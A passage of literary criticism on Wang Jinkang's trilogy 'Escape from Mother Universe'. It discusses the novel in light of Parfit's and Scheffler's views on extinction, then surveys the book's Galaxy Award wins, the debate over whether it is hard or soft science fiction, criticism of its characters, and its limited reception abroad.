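None of these critics discusses Derek Parfit or Samuel Scheffler, but both philosophers' work on the end of humanity helps to distinguish ideas that the motto treats as one.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expects most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater. In a world of eight billion people, the second war kills only 80 million more than the first, but it also ends human history. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years.

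On this view, sending the eggs could be the most valuable thing anyone does in the first novel, even though it rescues nobody. But Parfit does not say that the group matters in itself. He gives two reasons why extinction would be so bad, and they apply differently to Planet G. The first is the loss of all the happiness that future people could have had, and the second is the loss of the sciences, the arts and moral progress. The G people could make up for the first loss if they are happy, but not for the second before Chu Wenji teaches them. Neither reason excuses the massacre, which on Parfit's reckoning is still an enormous evil.

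In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler considers how the prospect of human extinction would affect people who are alive now. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also uses the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more children are born and nobody dies early. He conjectures that in either case people would lose much of their interest in what they do, and not only in long projects such as cancer research. He concludes that, in some respects, the survival of people who do not yet exist matters more to us than our own.

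The people in Qi County behave roughly as this conjecture would suggest, but they are an imperfect test of it because they expect the disaster to kill them too, and Scheffler designed his examples to exclude that fear. Leziyou supports his idea more strongly. Its members work on ships and eggs that many of them will never benefit from, and the work makes sense to them because somebody will come after them.

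Scheffler also discusses the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Like the man of Qi, the boy is funny because the danger, though real or imaginable, is too remote to affect what he should do today, unlike the danger in Wang's novel.

Scheffler's account also explains why the eggs alone might offer little comfort. He argues that people want what they value to continue, and someone who valued music, kindness or the Earth itself would find little of that in the G people who first landed. Yu Leshui, who wanted others to leave but could not bring herself to go with them, would probably have understood this.

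## How Chinese critics and readers received the book

### Prizes

*Escape from Mother Universe* won two prizes at the 25th Galaxy Awards (银河奖) in Shanghai on 20 September 2014. The Galaxy was for a long time China's only science-fiction award. Amazing Stories' *Report on the Award Ceremony of the 25th Galaxy Awards* (2014) lists the prizes as Best Novel, with a cheque for 100,000 yuan, and Best Original Book. File 770's *China's Galaxy Awards at 25* gives the same results. Some lists put the prize under 2013, probably because the book came out that year.

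The judges already knew Wang's work. *Science Fiction World*, the magazine that runs the awards, co-published the novel and, by Xu's count, had printed 49 of his stories. Once, only the magazine's own publications could win. By 2014 any science fiction published in China was eligible, but the magazine's own book still won twice. The prizes are good evidence that people who knew Wang's work well thought highly of him, but weaker evidence that this was the best novel of its year.

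The World Chinese Science Fiction Association, a separate body, has run the Xingyun (Nebula) Awards since 2010. Baoshu's *Ruins of Time* won the 2014 prize for best novel, as Global Times' *Ruins of Time wins sci-fi award* (2014) reported. In the novel, a failed experiment sends the world back to the same moment every twenty hours, and only some people remember.

The sequels also won prizes. Locus' *2017 Galaxy Awards* (2017) lists the second novel as Best Chinese Book, although Best Novel went to Jiang Bo. The third later shared the Best Chinese Book prize, and Amazing Stories' *The 11th Xingyun Nebula Awards for Global Chinese Science Fiction Finalists* (2020) lists it among the Xingyun finalists. Only the first of the three novels won the Galaxy Award for Best Novel.

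None of this shows much about how ordinary readers received the book. Regina Kanyu Wang, who covered the Shanghai ceremony for Amazing Stories, saw a queue at least 100 metres long at the signing session afterwards, but it was for Liu Cixin, who had not won an award that day.

### The first responses

Liu had already lent the novel some of his popularity by writing its preface. Zhang quotes his phrase "precious experience of doomsday" (珍贵的末日体验) and takes it to refer to the way the disaster makes readers reimagine society. The word "precious" also makes sense for a simpler reason. People can learn from most disasters after they happen, but they can learn from extinction only by imagining it beforehand.

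Zhang connects the preface with an essay in which Liu accused mainstream literature of dealing only with human beings and the self, and called this humanity's "super-narcissism". Zhang thinks the trilogy makes readers look up at the stars, at least for a moment, and then see their own society as if it were strange. Zhang says criticism might start there, but does not promise that this will make a better world.

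Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science in Shanghai, and Liu Bing, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, published an early review, written as a conversation, in the book-review weekly 文汇读书周报 on 4 April 2014. Its title, 应对宇宙灾变的新预案, means roughly "A new contingency plan for cosmic catastrophe". In the passage that Zhang quotes, Jiang says that Wang was trying to break new ground by working at hard science fiction instead of putting ethical concerns, his strength, at the centre as he had before. Jiang found Wang's earlier books "relatively soft", above all *Ant Life*. In that book, according to SF Encyclopedia, a scientist exiled to the countryside during the Cultural Revolution extracts an "altruism serum" from ants.

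Jiang could judge only the first volume. Zhang also finds it more technical than its sequels, and thinks that Wang returned to the conflict between technology and ethics in the second volume. But even the first contains many ethical decisions, such as what to do about people who would rather die now than wait for the disaster. Wang was also still interested in the subject. On the day he collected his prizes, he gave a talk on posthumanism, and Regina Kanyu Wang writes that she had never heard anyone use the term in Chinese before.

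A book of essays on Wang's work, 中国科幻的思想者 (roughly "A thinker of Chinese science fiction"), appeared in May 2016. Hu Sile (2016) reviewed it in *“老王”的科幻长征* ("Old Wang's science-fiction Long March") and summarised some of the contributors' views. Liu Bing values Wang for using stories to convey humane ideas and to make readers think about how science and society affect each other. Zhang Yiwu of Peking University is more interested in the freedom of Wang's imagination, and wants Chinese literature as a whole to be less rigid about genre.

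### Hard or soft

Jiang's remark is part of a longer disagreement about whether Wang writes hard science fiction, in which the story depends on science, or soft science fiction, which focuses more on people and society. The 2016 book includes Xu Yanli's essay on *Escape from Mother Universe*, 绝地挣扎与自我救赎 (roughly "Desperate struggle and self-rescue"). Zhang quotes a sentence from it in which Xu says that anyone can see how "hard" Wang's fiction is compared with "soft" fiction that relies on plot twists.

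Xu and Jiang therefore seem to agree about this novel but disagree about Wang's earlier work, partly because they define hard science fiction differently. Xu contrasts science with plot, whereas Jiang contrasts it with ethics. Wang's "Leopard" (豹), about a sprinter whose added leopard genes make him violent, could be hard by Xu's test and soft by Jiang's.

Zhang cites a third critic, Song Mingwei, who treats Wang's story "The Reincarnated Giant" as representative of a Chinese "new wave" and calls it a grotesque fable about China's uncontrollable desire for development. Song Mingwei (2016), in *再現「不可見」之物* ("Representing the 'invisible'"), defines the new wave as avant-garde science fiction that subverts the conventions of the text. This view need not contradict Xu's, though Zhang presents the two as opposites. Song's main examples are Han Song and Liu Cixin, and Wang, writing in 科普时报, counts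 most of Liu's fiction as core science fiction. A story can evidently be both new wave and close to hard science fiction.

Zhang concludes that the two labels are too crude for Wang and prefers Wang's own idea of a core with other works around it. Zhang compares this to 差序格局, the sociologist Fei Xiaotong's term for Chinese society, in which a person's ties weaken as they spread outwards, like ripples on a pond. Zhang places the whole trilogy within core science fiction. Its "ultra-hard" core of shrinking space and faster-than-light ships drives Wang's thinking about history and how people treat each other. Zhang suspects that with the core alone, the books might have resembled some of the cruder American space operas.

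Zhang's description fits the trilogy better than either label, although it still relies on the word "hard." The most useful part of the argument is that science and human concerns do not compete for space, so a book can have a lot of both. Circles around a centre don't really capture this, because they measure only one thing.

Xu has since offered length as another explanation for the variety in Wang's work. Wang builds each short story around a scientific idea, reasons in the novellas about matters that science cannot settle, and is most philosophical in the novels. When Xu talked to him in August 2020, Wang agreed that his work varied more with length than with the stage of his career. *Escape from Mother Universe* fits the pattern a little awkwardly, since it is a very long novel with a great deal of invented physics.

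Li's 2023 study covers the trilogy and *Be with Me*, Wang's earlier novel about God as an alien. Li finds four features in these books: scientific rationality, plots set up like fairy tales, a duality of human and God, and compassion governed by reason. Li concludes that Wang has built a bridge between science and the humanities, an image Hu had used seven years earlier. The description is friendly but a bit too peaceful for this trilogy, in which people brought up almost entirely on science kill nearly everyone on Earth.

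### Characters and plots

Guo records several common complaints about Wang's work but does not name anyone who makes them or estimate how many readers agree. Besides the objections to "stay alive, leave seed", the complaints are about his characters and plots.

Some readers complain that Wang's characters show "straight-man" thinking (直男思维). In Chinese slang, a 直男 is a man who is oblivious to other people's feelings, particularly women's. Guo explains that the characters are types, sometimes one-dimensional, and that Wang does not describe the darker and more complicated parts of human nature with enough subtlety. Other readers find the plots far-fetched because Wang adds so much culture and religion to hard science fiction that the result can seem absurd.

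Guo grants that these complaints are partly true but responds, as with the objections to the motto, that young readers have drifted from Chinese tradition. This is a poor answer to a complaint about craft, since a reader who knows the *Analects* well could still find a character flat. Xu, who ranks Wang's thought among the deepest in Chinese science fiction, also concedes that his characters and narrative technique may not be outstanding.

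Chu Guifu is the best counterexample. Guo calls him a distinctive "typical character" (典型人物), which is praise in Chinese criticism. The term comes from Marxist writing on realism and means an individual in whom readers can recognise a whole social group. A former gangster who devotes himself to guarding other people's children has more than one side. Chu Wenji looks much flatter, because a character who embodies an ideal is unlikely to surprise readers.

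The charge of a male outlook is most interesting when applied to Yu Leshui. Guo traces her name to two classical passages, one in which the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi discusses whether anyone can know that fish are happy, and one in which Confucius says that the wise take pleasure in water. Guo admires her for staying in a sexless marriage and keeping her bond with Ji Renrui platonic, which Guo thinks shows the self-restraint that Confucian goodness requires. A less sympathetic reader could use the same facts against Wang, because Yu is the moral centre of the story partly because of what she gives up for a genius. But she also helps to found Leziyou, writes the history of the escape and decides for herself whether to leave the Earth. Guo explains "straight-man" thinking without mentioning women, and never discusses whether Wang's portrayal of Yu reflects a male outlook.

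Wang gave relationships more room in the last volume, *Cosmic Crystal Egg*. In a 2019 newspaper review quoted by Zhang, Xu says the book turns from events in the universe to people's feelings, and calls it an all-out attempt to get close to literary fiction. Zhang agrees that there is more about relationships, including a love story and a friendship between the characters Doudou and Yuanyuan. But Zhang doesn't think Wang changed direction, because the search for the centre of space still drives the plot.

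Li's comparison with fairy tales is a better defence of the far-fetched plots than Guo's. Nobody expects a fairy tale to be likely, and a gangster who becomes a god or a beautiful survivor who tames her family's killers would fit easily into one. But this defence is limited, because Wang himself asks for impossible events to be treated rationally, and the accidents that turn Chu Wenji from an avenger into a teacher sound more convenient than rational.

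Guo also describes the trilogy as a tribute to the grand narratives of the 1980s and, to some extent, the end of an idealistic and optimistic kind of Chinese science fiction. Young readers were probably cool toward the book more because it is deliberately old-fashioned than because they were ignorant of tradition.

Hu, a self-described fan who has a doctorate and works at an institute for Chinese medicine, is warmer towards Wang than some others. Hu thinks Wang's prose is good enough for romances or martial-arts novels, and reports that countless people call Wang China's Dan Brown or China's John Wyndham.

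### Little notice abroad

SF Encyclopedia, in an entry updated in September 2025, describes it as inexplicable that both older and younger writers have overshadowed Wang in translation, given his "massive appeal" at home. Some of the reasons are fairly clear. *Escape from Mother Universe* won its prizes less than two months before *The Three-Body Problem* came out in English. At the Xingyun ceremony that November, the American writer Ken Liu received a special prize for his translations, which included *The Three-Body Problem*. That book was now an obvious choice for a foreign publisher who wanted a long Chinese novel about a threat from space.

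The other route into English suited short fiction. Amazing Stories reports that Storycom, which funded the Galaxy prize money, also supported a project to translate one Chinese short story for each issue of the American magazine *Clarkesworld*. Wang's "Seeds of Mercury", also short fiction, reached English readers in 2023, two decades after he wrote it, and earned a Hugo nomination the following year. Wang told Locus in 2024 that Chinese short fiction was already world-class and needed only translation and promotion, but that Chinese novels were relatively weak, apart from *The Three-Body Problem* and some other excellent exceptions.

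Readers abroad would have had trouble following the trilogy through the prize lists because of how English reports translated the titles. They call the first book *Escaping the Mother Universe* and the third *The Cosmic Egg*. The second appears as *Mother Heaven and Father Earth*, which swaps "Mother" and "Father".
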